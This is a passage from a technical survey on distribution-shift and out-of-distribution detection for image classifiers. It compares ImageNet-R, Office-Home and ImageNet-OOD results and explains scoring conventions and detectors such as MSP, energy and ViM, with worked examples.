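Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 11 points but its error on renditions by only one. ResNeXt-101 has a lower mCE when trained on heavily altered images (DeepAugment and AugMix) than when pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, but it makes about twice as many mistakes on renditions. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on renditions such as drawings and toys, and vice versa.

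Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the high error on renditions partly to ImageNet networks' heavy reliance on surface texture, such as fur or bark. A rendition often changes the texture while keeping the shape. The results for style transfer, which repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks, fit this explanation. It raises ResNet-50's error on photographs by one percentage point but lowers its error on renditions by more than five. Training with speckle noise, a simpler alteration, lowers the error on renditions by less than two points.

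The Instagram result has another possible explanation. Renditions are common on Instagram, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that network at all. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, likewise found that accuracy on ImageNet-R depends strongly on which web images a network has trained on. (The original study's supplement puts the Instagram improvement at 37.5%, but the two error rates it gives differ by 33.3 points.)

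### Office-Home's four domains

Venkateswara and colleagues built Office-Home because the usual datasets for domain adaptation were too small for deep networks. The most popular one, Office, had about 4,100 images in 31 categories. Office-Home has around 15,500 images in 65 categories.

| Domain | Contents | Source | Images in smallest category | Smallest image (pixels) | Largest image (pixels) |
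|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Sketches, paintings, ornaments | Sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr | 15 | 117 × 85 | 4384 × 2686 |
| Clipart | Clip art | Several clip-art sites | 39 | 18 × 18 | 2400 × 2400 |
| Product | Objects without a background | Amazon | 38 | 75 × 63 | 2560 × 2560 |
| Real-World | Photographs from a regular camera | Sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr | 23 | 88 × 80 | 6500 × 4900 |

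The team downloaded the images, using a web crawler for the Product domain, and filtered them by hand for quality, size and content. They struggled most to find enough public-domain pictures of every object in every domain.

Published counts of the images vary slightly. *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments* (2020) gives 15,599. The original paper also reports an average of around 70 images per category, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 15,500. Dividing that total by 65 categories in each of four domains gives an average of about 60 images per category in each domain.

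Office-Home is small for testing detectors. The smallest category in Art has 15 images, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that category by almost seven percentage points. An average domain has about 3,900 images, enough for only three non-overlapping windows of 1,000. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% takes many more windows, so an experimenter has to use smaller windows or reuse images.

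Any of Office-Home's four domains can serve as the "normal" source domain, on which the classifier trains, and any of the other three can be the target. This makes 12 source-target pairs, so a claim that a detector works on Office-Home means little unless it states which pairs were tested.

### Accuracy on the twelve pairs

The next table shows the percentage of target images that Venkateswara and colleagues' own adaptation method labelled correctly in 2017.

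| Source | Target: Art | Target: Clipart | Target: Product | Target: Real-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | – | 31.6 | 40.8 | 51.7 |
| Clipart | 34.7 | – | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Product | 29.9 | 39.6 | – | 60.7 |
| Real-World | 45.0 | 45.1 | 62.5 | – |

The average is 45.5%. Low accuracy on a target can have causes other than the shift. Venkateswara and colleagues also trained and tested a simple linear classifier within each domain, and it scored 45.0% on Art, 54.0% on Clipart, 66.4% on Product and 59.7% on Real-World. The network that learned its labels from Real-World photographs got the same score on Art. The two methods differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that Art is hard even for a classifier trained on it. If a classifier's accuracy falls when it is moved from Product to Art, the drop reflects both the shift and the harder pictures.

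Scores have roughly doubled since then. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, had two separate entries for unsupervised domain adaptation on Office-Home, with best averages of 91.4% and 92.2%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because such sites copy figures from papers with different set-ups. The best listed average for domain generalisation, in which the developer sees no images from the target domain, was 85.1%. That task is closer to the situation of a deployed classifier that is given images from a new domain without warning.

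Much of the improvement probably comes from stronger pretrained networks. On another leaderboard, HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Office Home*, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 59.9%. A method that adapts CLIP scores 75.3% with a ResNet-50-type network and 85.7% with a newer type. *UDA-Bench* (2024), a controlled comparison of adaptation methods, found that adaptation helps less as the underlying network improves.

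Older networks still score much lower in recent work. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, report 60.8% on Office-Home for a ResNet-50 without adaptation. They also tried a common remedy for corrupted images, which uses the test images to recalculate the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 18.0% to 31.5%, but accuracy on Office-Home fell slightly to 60.4%. The losses on Office-Home therefore seem to have less to do with simple image statistics than the losses from noise or blur. However, the same remedy helped considerably on PACS, a smaller set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, so this isn't a general rule about changes of style.

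### The A-distance is already a shift detector

Venkateswara and colleagues also measured how different the domains are, with a quantity called the A-distance. They trained a classifier to tell which of two domains an image comes from. It answers "Art" or "Product", not "kettle" or "chair". If ε is its error rate on images it hasn't trained on, the approximate distance is

A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

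If the classifier can only guess, its error rate ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is always right, the distance is 2. An error rate of 0.05 gives 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, so the domains are almost completely separable. An error rate of 0.40 gives 2(1 − 0.80) = 0.4, so the domains overlap heavily.

This becomes a window detector with one more step. The operator takes equal numbers of reference and recent images, trains the domain classifier on some of each, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has shifted, the classifier is right about half the time on the test images. The detector raises an alarm when the classifier is right more often than chance can plausibly explain.

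If the error rate on the test images is 0.40, a test set of 20 images gives 12 correct answers. Coin tosses would do at least that well 25% of the time, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises no alarm. With 100 test images, the same error rate gives 60 correct answers. Coin tosses would do at least that well only 2.8% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm. At an error rate of 0.05, 20 images are enough, because the chance of getting 19 or more correct by luck is about one in 50,000.

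The two samples need to be the same size, or the formula needs adjusting. If 70% of the images come from one domain, a classifier that always names that domain has an error rate of 0.30, and the formula gives a distance of 0.8 even though the classifier has learned nothing about the images. The coin-toss calculation also assumes a single set of test images. Venkateswara and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. This is a good way to estimate ε, but the five results are not independent, so the coin-toss probabilities are only approximate.

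The distance also depends on how the network represents the images. Venkateswara and colleagues measured it on the internal signals of three networks given the same images. It was smallest for their own network, which was trained explicitly to make the source and target signals similar. A detector that reads the signals of an adapted network may therefore miss a shift that is obvious in the images.

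The A-distance doesn't predict accuracy on its own either. It is the same whichever domain is the source, since one classifier separates Art from Product in both cases, but accuracy depends on the direction. The 2017 method labelled 40.8% of images correctly going from Art to Product and 29.9% going from Product to Art.

### What changes besides style

A domain classifier or a shift detector can use any difference between two sets of images, including differences unrelated to artistic style. Neither ImageNet-R nor Office-Home holds these other differences constant.

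| Property | ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-R | Between Office-Home domains |
|---|---|---|
| Source website | Partly the same, since both use Flickr | Product comes only from Amazon, Clipart from clip-art sites |
| Background | Uncontrolled (paper, skin, cloth, walls) | Absent in Product, uncontrolled elsewhere |
| Resolution | Uncontrolled | From 18 × 18 to 6500 × 4900 pixels |
| Object size in the frame | Uncontrolled | Probably larger in Product |
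| Class proportions | Equal in ImageNet-200, probably unequal in ImageNet-R | Somewhat different in each domain |

The source website matters because sites process images differently, for instance with different compression settings. The problem is smaller for ImageNet-R than for Office-Home. Feuer and colleagues mention a dataset that adds Flickr captions to nearly 450,000 ImageNet images, about a third of the training set, so ImageNet itself draws heavily on Flickr. In Office-Home, every Product image comes from Amazon, which isn't a stated source for any other domain. Art and Real-World images came from the same two sites, DeviantArt and Flickr, but Venkateswara and colleagues don't give the split. If most of Art came from DeviantArt and most of Real-World from Flickr, the website would still reveal the domain.

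Background may be the easiest cue. The Product images have none, so a rule based only on the corners of each picture would probably separate many of them from Real-World photographs. This rule would score well as a shift detector on this pair without using the object, but it would not help a shop detect that its product photographs had become blurred.

Resizing every image to a standard 224 × 224 pixels does not remove the differences in resolution. The smallest clip-art image is enlarged about twelvefold in each direction and becomes soft or blocky, while the largest photograph shrinks to a small fraction of its width and stays sharp. A detector that responds to this difference is detecting blur, which ImageNet-C tests with far better control.

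According to Jang and Chung, Office-Home's domains differ in class proportions as well as style, though not greatly, so there is also a label shift. Jang and Chung built a module that corrects a classifier's outputs for changed proportions. Adding it to the normalisation remedy raised accuracy from 60.4% to 61.0% on Office-Home and from 72.5% to 76.4% on PACS. The small gain on Office-Home is consistent with a small label shift, but it isn't strong evidence, because the module estimates proportions from small batches, and a few dozen images give a poor estimate for 65 categories.

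The number of available renditions varied from class to class in ImageNet-R, so its classes probably differ in size. Experimenters can correct for this by drawing the same number of images per class from both sets. In Office-Home, the smallest category in Art has 15 images, so a sample balanced across the 65 categories can have at most 975. Measuring false alarms requires two separate samples from Art, which limits each one to seven images per category, or 455 images.

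Equal class proportions remove only the label shift. Testing whether a detector responds to background or resolution requires changing those properties directly. For example, an experimenter could cut the objects out of Real-World photographs and place them on a white background, or shrink all images to the same low resolution and then enlarge them again. If the detection score then falls sharply, much of the original score came from something other than style.

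### How reliable are the labels?

The photographs in ImageNet-200 inherit ImageNet's label errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses two sets of corrected labels for the whole validation set. According to one set, 11.1% of the original labels name an object that isn't in the picture. According to the other, ImageNet-ReaL, 15.7% do. For 14% of images, the two sets disagree about whether the original label is right. A further 30% of images show several labelled objects, so the original label is only one of the correct answers. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of about 20%, so the estimated error rate depends a good deal on the method.

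ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-200 is 7.9%, less than any of these estimates for the full set. The 200 classes may have cleaner labels than the rest, or the network may reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes because its training data contain similar ones. We can't distinguish these explanations from the error rate alone.

There appears to be no published audit of ImageNet-R's labels. The two rounds of human checking during its construction are a good sign, but not an independent test. The closest thing to an audit involves ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images from seven ImageNet-style datasets, some of which contain renditions. Its makers kept the images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 differently zoomed crops. One annotator, who could not see the original labels, found that 41% of the kept images from outside ImageNet itself were mislabelled.

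That figure is weak evidence about ImageNet-R as a whole, because selecting images that a classifier gets wrong also selects for wrong labels. Guo measured this effect on the ImageNet validation set, where all 66 classifiers in one group failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Hendrycks and colleagues did not select ImageNet-R's images by whether classifiers failed on them, so there is no reason to expect such a high rate there. But the renditions that every network gets wrong may include many with wrong labels, so they can't be assumed to be the hardest drawings.

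Even without an audit, we can estimate how much label errors could matter. If 11% of ImageNet-R's labels were wrong, as in ImageNet, they could account for at most 11 of ResNet-50's 64 percentage points of error. They could account for almost half of the 24% error of the network pretrained on Instagram, so label quality matters more as classifiers improve.

There is even less evidence about label errors in Office-Home. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes the dataset as "inherently clean", which is an untested assumption, and then deliberately changes 40% of its labels to test a method for coping with errors. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021), in *Adaptiope*, found ambiguous labels and poor annotation in common domain-adaptation datasets. They cleaned the older Office dataset by hand, and their supplement includes examples of wrong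 labels in its Amazon domain. Office-Home's Product domain comes from the same website and contains the same kind of image, so similar errors would not be surprising, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Some of Office-Home's categories also overlap. The list includes both desk lamps and lamp shades, and both monitors and televisions. A painting of a desk can show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are separate categories, but each image has only one label. Images like this should be less common in Product, where the object usually appears alone. The domains therefore also differ in how ambiguous their labels are, and this ambiguity lowers accuracy on Art separately from any effect of artistic style.

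The best recent scores give a loose upper limit on Office-Home's label errors. If a classifier agrees with 92% of the labels, as the figures on Wizwand suggest, no more than about 8% can be wrong, unless the classifier has learned to repeat the errors. It may well have learned some of them, since its training labels came from the same collectors.

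## Should a detector flag a blurred or drawn dog?

Whether a shift detector should flag a blurred photograph of a dog depends on what the operator does with flagged pictures. A technician looking for faulty lenses needs to see the picture even if the classifier labelled it correctly. A shop whose staff relabel flagged pictures by hand needs the detector to flag only those the classifier got wrong. A biologist collecting unknown species doesn't need any pictures of dogs. Researchers score detectors under three conventions that roughly match these uses, and a detector can do well under one and badly under another.

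### The three conventions

Write y for an image's correct label and ŷ for the label that the classifier gives it.

| Convention | A detector should flag an image if | Blurred dog, labelled correctly | Blurred dog, labelled wrongly | Unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every shift | it comes from a different distribution than the training images | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Full-spectrum detection | y is not one of the training classes | Pass | Pass | Flag |
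| Failure detection | ŷ ≠ y | Pass | Flag | Flag |

The most literal reading of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is that a detector should flag every shift. According to Yang and colleagues, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) was the first work on OOD detection to consider covariate shift, and it counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) also treat pictures that look different but show a known class as a kind of OOD data. They argue that a model in a car or a hospital should be able to identify unfamiliar inputs. A practical argument for flagging is that a developer who has tested a classifier only on clean photographs doesn't know how accurate it is on drawings.

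Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) use ImageNet-R in *Combine and Conquer* as a shift that a detector should catch. They write that practitioners should focus on shifts that lower accuracy rather than harmless ones, but their benchmark counts a batch of renditions as shifted whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

It is hard to say where a shift begins. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that nobody has defined how much variation still counts as normal. ImageNet itself contains some blurry photographs. If a benchmark labels those ID and a lightly blurred copy of a sharp photograph OOD, it penalises a detector for giving two equally blurry pictures the same score.

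Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for full-spectrum detection. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. Many systems also withhold the classifier's answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging every blurred dog throws away correct answers. A weakness of this convention is that a detector also gets credit for passing blurred dogs that the classifier mistakes for cats.

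Jaeger and colleagues argue for failure detection, which tests whether a detector catches the classifier's mistakes. They point out that most papers on OOD detection give catching mistakes as their purpose, but test whether the detector can tell two datasets apart.

This convention has costs as well. The set of images to flag changes whenever the developer retrains the classifier. An error in the dataset's labels can turn a correct answer into a "failure" that the detector should have caught. And a detector that flags all mistakes doesn't separate new classes from misread old ones, which matters to someone who wants to collect new classes. Yang and colleagues note that this use is becoming more common with systems that keep learning after deployment. (Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch is a different task, because it doesn't require finding the individual mistakes.)

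### Scoring eight pictures under each convention

Suppose a classifier and two detectors process the following eight pictures. Higher scores are more suspicious.

| Picture | Classifier's label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a terrier | Right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of an orange | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blurred terrier | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred beagle | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.9 |
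| Drawn terrier | Right | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Drawn beagle | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unknown species 1 | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Unknown species 2 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Detector A responds mostly to how unusual a picture looks, and detector B to how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. Each fraction below is the share of pairs ordered correctly.

| Convention | Pictures to flag | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
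|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every shift | 6 | 12/12 = 100% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Full-spectrum detection | 2 | 5/12 = 42% | 6/12 = 50% |
| Failure detection | 5 | 9/15 = 60% | 14/15 = 93% |

Detector A is perfect if the goal is to flag every shifted image, but worse than chance if the goal is to flag only images of new classes. Detector B is better at catching the classifier's mistakes, but no better than chance at detecting the unknown species.

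No detector could score 100% in all three rows. To flag every shift, it must rank the blurred terrier as more suspicious than the clean photograph of the orange, because only the terrier has shifted. To detect failures, it must reverse that ranking, because the classifier got only the orange wrong. The two conventions conflict whenever a classifier gets some clean photographs wrong and some shifted ones right, as classifiers always do in practice.

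A detector can score 100% on both full-spectrum detection and failure detection if it ranks unknown species highest, misclassified pictures of known classes next, and correctly classified pictures lowest. It would still need a different threshold for each task, because only failure detection should flag the middle group.

### Counting the classifier's mistakes as well

The AUROC for failure detection can rise even though the system as a whole has got worse, for example when a change to the classifier adds ten mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The experimenter records the classifier's error rate on the least suspicious picture, then on the two least suspicious, and so on up to the whole set. The AURC is the average of these error rates, and lower is better.

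For detector B, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, so the AURC is 0.33, compared with 0.52 for detector A. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.29, because the classifier gets five of the eight pictures wrong. A better classifier would lower that minimum.

Failure AUROC and AURC can disagree on real data. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which trains a separate network to estimate confidence, with a method that runs the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. ConfidNet had the better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the averaging method made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

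Across six datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that consistently beat scores based on the plain softmax. Detectors designed for new classes mostly did worse on covariate shift. One of them, the maximum logit, uses the largest class output before the softmax. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with new classes from Tiny ImageNet (AURC 0.270 against 0.321; lower is better), but worse with corrupted CIFAR-100 images (0.312 against 0.289). These corruption tests applied the 15 ImageNet-C types to small CIFAR images, so they are only indirect evidence about ImageNet-C itself.

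### How the MSP, energy and ViM scores work

The MSP uses only the differences between the classifier's outputs. Class outputs of 4, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 84%, and so do outputs of 14, 12 and 11. The energy score also depends on how large the outputs are. For K classes with outputs z₁ to z_K, it is

E(x) = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The energy is −4.17 for outputs of 4, 2 and 1, and −14.17 for outputs of 14, 12 and 11. A higher energy (closer to zero here) is more suspicious because it means the classifier responded only weakly to every class.

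Take a classifier for Norwich terriers, Norfolk terriers and oranges. The two pictures below get opposite rankings from the two scores.

| Picture | Class outputs | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown object | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | −4.17 |
| A terrier that could be either breed | 8, 7, 1 | 73% | −8.31 |

The terrier, which the classifier may well get wrong, has the lower MSP, and the unknown object has the higher energy. In this example, MSP is better for separating likely mistakes from confident answers, and energy is better for finding new classes.

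ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds information from deeper inside the network. Before a network computes its class outputs, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features. ViM uses the training images to find the directions in which these features vary most. For a new image, it measures the length r of the part of the features that lies outside those directions. It multiplies r by a constant α, chosen so that on training images the average of αr equals the average of the largest class output. The result serves as the output of an extra class, "none of the above", and the softmax probability of that class is the score:

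ViM(x) = e^(αr) / (e^(αr) + e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

Let α be 0.5 and the class outputs again be 4, 2 and 1. If r is 6, the extra output is 3 and the score is 20.1/84.8, or 24%. If r is 12, the extra output is 6 and the score is 86%. The classifier gives the same label with the same MSP in both cases. A drawn dog with unusual features can therefore get a very high ViM score even when the classifier labels it correctly and with confidence.

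Rounding can lower the measured performance of the MSP. Computers usually store the outputs and probabilities with about seven significant digits (32 bits), so very high probabilities are rounded to exactly 1 and their order is lost. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on a dataset built from ImageNet photographs. The failure AUROC of the MSP was 88.9% at 32 bits and 94.4% at 64 bits. Some of the gains reported for newer scores over the MSP on such networks may therefore come from rounding.

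### Adding shifted images to the ID side in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 tests nearly 40 methods, and its full-spectrum part treats all images of known classes as ID. For the main ImageNet benchmark, Zhang and colleagues start with 45,000 clean validation photographs and keep the other 5,000 for tuning. They then add three sets of shifted images:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn at random from the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity
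- all 30,000 images of ImageNet-R
- ImageNet-V2, a set of about 10,000 newer photographs of ImageNet's classes that other researchers collected to test whether accuracy scores hold on fresh data

The new classes that the detector should flag come in two groups. The "near-OOD" group has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K (SSB-hard) and 5,879 hand-picked images (NINCO). The "far-OOD" group has plants, textures and assorted web photographs. Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the groups by how hard detectors found them, which partly explains the low scores on near-OOD. It does not explain why scores drop further when shifted images are added to the ID set.

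On near-OOD with a ResNet-50, the AUROC of the MSP drops from 76.02% on clean photographs to 60.79% once shifted images are included. Most other methods also lose more than ten percentage points. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort images into broad groups and then into classes, loses the least, dropping from 72.85% to 66.17%, and overtakes the MSP.

Both full-spectrum scores still look better than chance, but they are averages over clean and shifted images. The AUROC is a share of pairs, so the score for a pooled ID set is a weighted average of the scores for its parts. Zhang and colleagues describe the clean and shifted images as forming the ID set together. If this means that every image counts equally, then

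pooled AUROC = (45,000 × clean AUROC + 50,000 × shifted AUROC) / 95,000

For the MSP, the score on the shifted images alone works out to (95 × 60.79 − 45 × 76.02) / 50, or about 47%. This means that slightly more than half the time, the MSP ranks a random shifted image of a known class as more suspicious than a random image of a new class. The pooled score is higher, at 61%, because nearly half of the ID images are clean.

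The result depends on the weights. If the four ID sources counted equally, whatever their size, the shifted part would be above chance.

| Detector | Clean ID images only | Clean and shifted ID images | Implied for shifted images, equal weight per image | Implied for shifted images, equal weight per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% | 56% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% | 64% |

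Either way, the MSP does much worse on shifted images than the pooled score suggests, and the gap between MOS and the MSP is larger. For far-OOD, the MSP drops from 85.23% to 72.32%, and the same calculation with equal weight per image gives about 61% for the shifted images. The MSP can therefore separate many drawings of dogs from plants and textures, but can barely separate them from new objects that resemble ImageNet's classes.

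The pooled score weights every image equally, so it is also a poor measure of how a detector handles severe corruption. ImageNet-R makes up 32% of the ID images and ImageNet-C only 11%. Each ImageNet-C severity contributes about 2,000 images, or 2%, so a detector could flag every severity-5 image and barely lower its total score. Separate scores for each corruption type and severity would be far more useful to a camera operator worried about blur.

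The full-spectrum benchmark also illustrates the argument for failure detection. ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 54.4% of the pooled ID images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the pooled images, even though the classifier mislabels about 46% of them.

Making the classifier more robust seems to help the detector. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each photograph, raises the near-OOD full-spectrum AUROC of the MSP from 60.8% to 63.1% and that of SHE, another detector, from 61.2% to 69.7%. It also raises accuracy on the pooled ID images from 54.4% to 57.5%. These figures are for a network trained only on ImageNet, whereas detectors built on CLIP use a network that was probably trained on many drawings.

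### ImageNet-OOD, new classes that look like the old ones

A set of images with new classes usually differs from ImageNet in appearance too, because it comes from other websites or covers a narrow subject such as plants. A detector could flag it because of either the classes or the appearance. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two. Its 31,807 images come from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

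The main difficulty in building ImageNet-OOD was making sure that its classes were new. It excludes every class that contains an ImageNet class or is contained in one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. It also excludes all living things, because the underlying dictionary mixes biological terms with everyday ones. "Herbivore", for example, isn't listed above "cattle", though its pictures include cattle. Since the dataset has no unknown animals, applying its results to unknown species requires extrapolation. Some of the remaining classes were impossible to tell apart from ImageNet classes in pictures. Almost every photograph labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class. Choosing the final classes by hand took 20 hours, and a last check for wrongly labelled images took six more.

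Yang and colleagues then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the detectors. In the upper half, all images of known classes count as ID, and in the lower half, only those the classifier got right.

| Convention | Known-class images | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | Clean ImageNet | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
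| New classes only | ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| New classes only | ImageNet-R | 48.0 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| Failure detection | Clean ImageNet | 86.9 | 83.1 | 82.5 |
| Failure detection | ImageNet-C | 80.8 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Failure detection | ImageNet-R | 76.1 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

On ImageNet-R, ViM gives a known object in an unusual style a higher anomaly score than a photograph of a new object about 64% of the time. For the MSP, the rate is close to 50%. These rates come from direct measurement on unmixed sets, so they don't depend on how OpenOOD weights its images, and they make the 47% estimate for the MSP more plausible.

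Under failure detection, the same detectors reach 76.1% and 67.1% with the same scores on the same images. The only difference is which verdicts count as correct. Renditions that the classifier got wrong now count as OOD rather than ID, and the detectors tend to score them as suspicious.

Most of the progress that newer detectors had seemed to make on new classes also disappears on ImageNet-OOD. On OpenImage-O, a set of web photographs that other researchers had gathered for this purpose, ViM beats the MSP by 88.9% to 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, both score 79.8%, and the best of the nine detectors beats the MSP by 0.9 percentage points.

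Yang and colleagues also looked at where the small gains come from, by splitting the clean photographs according to whether the classifier was right.

| Comparison | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled photographs against new classes | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Wrongly labelled photographs against new classes | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| Correctly against wrongly labelled photographs | 86.4 | 76.2 |

For a classifier with 76% accuracy, energy loses about 1.1 points of overall AUROC on the photographs the classifier got right and gains about 1.8 on those it got wrong. The net gain of 0.7 comes entirely from passing more of the classifier's mistakes. The terrier that could be either breed is a plausible example, since its large outputs for two classes give it a low energy. A biologist who wants to flag only new classes would count this change as an improvement, but a shop that wants to catch errors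 would count it as a loss.

### Do detectors respond more to appearance than to new classes?

Yang and colleagues conclude that OOD detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that this difference is larger for newer detectors than for the MSP. Their results support the comparison with the MSP better than the general claim.

On ImageNet-R, all nine detectors score below 50% against new classes, consistent with the general claim. But on ImageNet-C, five of the nine score above 50%, including the MSP and energy. On average, these five rate a corrupted photograph of a known class as slightly less suspicious than a clean photograph of a new one. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the shifts. A charcoal sketch is a large change in appearance, whereas Yang and colleagues deliberately chose new classes whose pictures resemble ImageNet's. With a slight blur and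 a picture of a galaxy, the detector could rate the new class as more suspicious instead.

To allow for this, they sorted the images of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, so that all images in a group were about equally far from the nearest ImageNet photograph. They measured the distance with a separate network trained without labels on other pictures. They then fitted a line for each dataset that predicts the detection AUROC from the distance. For energy, the line starts at 85% to 87% for ImageNet-R and at 76% to 78% for ImageNet-OOD. The ranges also don't overlap for ViM or for ReAct, a method that caps unusually large features. They do overlap for the MSP, so the evidence for a difference there is weak.

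This is a fairer comparison than the raw scores, but it uses one classifier and one kind of covariate shift. It also measures distance with only one network, and another network might give quite different distances for a drawing and a photograph of a new object. The starting points are the lines' values at a distance of zero, where there may be few images, so they also depend on the slopes.

Flagging many renditions is justified because the classifier mislabels them. Yang and colleagues also report figures for only the images that the classifier labels correctly. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly labelled known-class images it also flagged.

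| Detector | Clean photographs flagged (%) | ImageNet-C images flagged (%) | ImageNet-R images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

If correctly labelled drawings looked as suspicious as new classes, the detectors would flag 75% of them. MSP flags 42%, so its chance-level result on ImageNet-R seems to come largely from drawings that the classifier misread. Energy and ViM flag more than MSP, but still less than 75%. Of the seven detectors tested, only Mahalanobis and KNN, which measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, exceed 75% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, only these two and ViM do.

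At least at this threshold, the general claim therefore fits the MSP and energy less well than it fits detectors that measure unusual features. Even the best of these numbers is bad for a photo app. If a user uploaded drawings, the MSP would reject 42% of the correct answers and ViM would reject 69%.

Dadalto and colleagues provide a partly independent check with a ResNet-50. ViM scores higher than the MSP on OpenImage-O, 90.3% to 84.1%, but lower on SSB-hard, 66.4% to 75.5%. SSB-hard takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K, so its pictures look more like the training images. On ImageNet-R, with three images at a time, ViM leads again, 92.2% to 83.6%. We'd expect this pattern if ViM's advantage comes mainly from appearance. But new classes were slightly easier to detect than renditions in the same study. In groups of three images, ViM scores 95.4% on OpenImage-O and the MSP 89.0%. OpenImage-O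 differs from ImageNet in its source as well as its classes, so these results don't show which kind of change matters more.

### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, measuring how well each detector separated ImageNet photographs from other images. They argue that a detector should score about 50% on every set of images in this test, because an untrained network has no training distribution.

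The detectors did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD. But they flagged severity-5 blur from ImageNet-C as OOD (AUROC above 50%) and tended to pass severity-5 noise and ImageNet-R as ID (AUROC below 50%). Results were mostly the same with two other types of network, except for ViM on one of them. This is probably because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, which changes the size of the signals in any network, trained or not.

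The experiment shows that part of a detector's response to blur can come from the pixels alone. It is weaker evidence about drawings, because detectors score renditions as less anomalous than ordinary photographs when the network is untrained, but more anomalous when it is trained. The bias in untrained networks therefore can't by itself explain why detectors on trained networks flag drawn dogs, and training must also contribute.

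If so, different training might reduce the problem. In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Yoon, Yoon and colleagues try to teach a classifier to ignore appearance. They partly cover an ImageNet photograph with noise and let an image generator restore it. They steer the generator away from the original class and towards a new one in the regions that matter most for the class, and preserve the regions that matter least. For example, a barn can become an airliner in similar surroundings. The classifier then learns to give all its classes equal probability on the altered picture, and the detector uses the energy score. With ImageNet-200 as the ID set, they report a near-OOD AUROC of about 88%, roughly six percentage points above earlier methods that also train on generated images.

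The near-OOD result suggests that an energy-based detector can learn to rely more on the object. But that result measures how well the detector identifies new classes, and a detector that has learned to ignore a familiar background may still flag a charcoal drawing of a familiar dog. Testing this would require treating ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C images as in-distribution and reporting a separate score for them.

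## How are detectors tested on batches and streams of images?

Researchers test a window detector by running it on many windows, some clean and some shifted, and counting the alarms. For a stream detector, they also choose how many clean images come before the shift and how suddenly it sets in. These choices can affect the result as much as the detector does. A badly chosen reference sample can even make a detector look good when it doesn't respond to the blur or drawings that make up the shift.

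### From 100 photographs to one verdict

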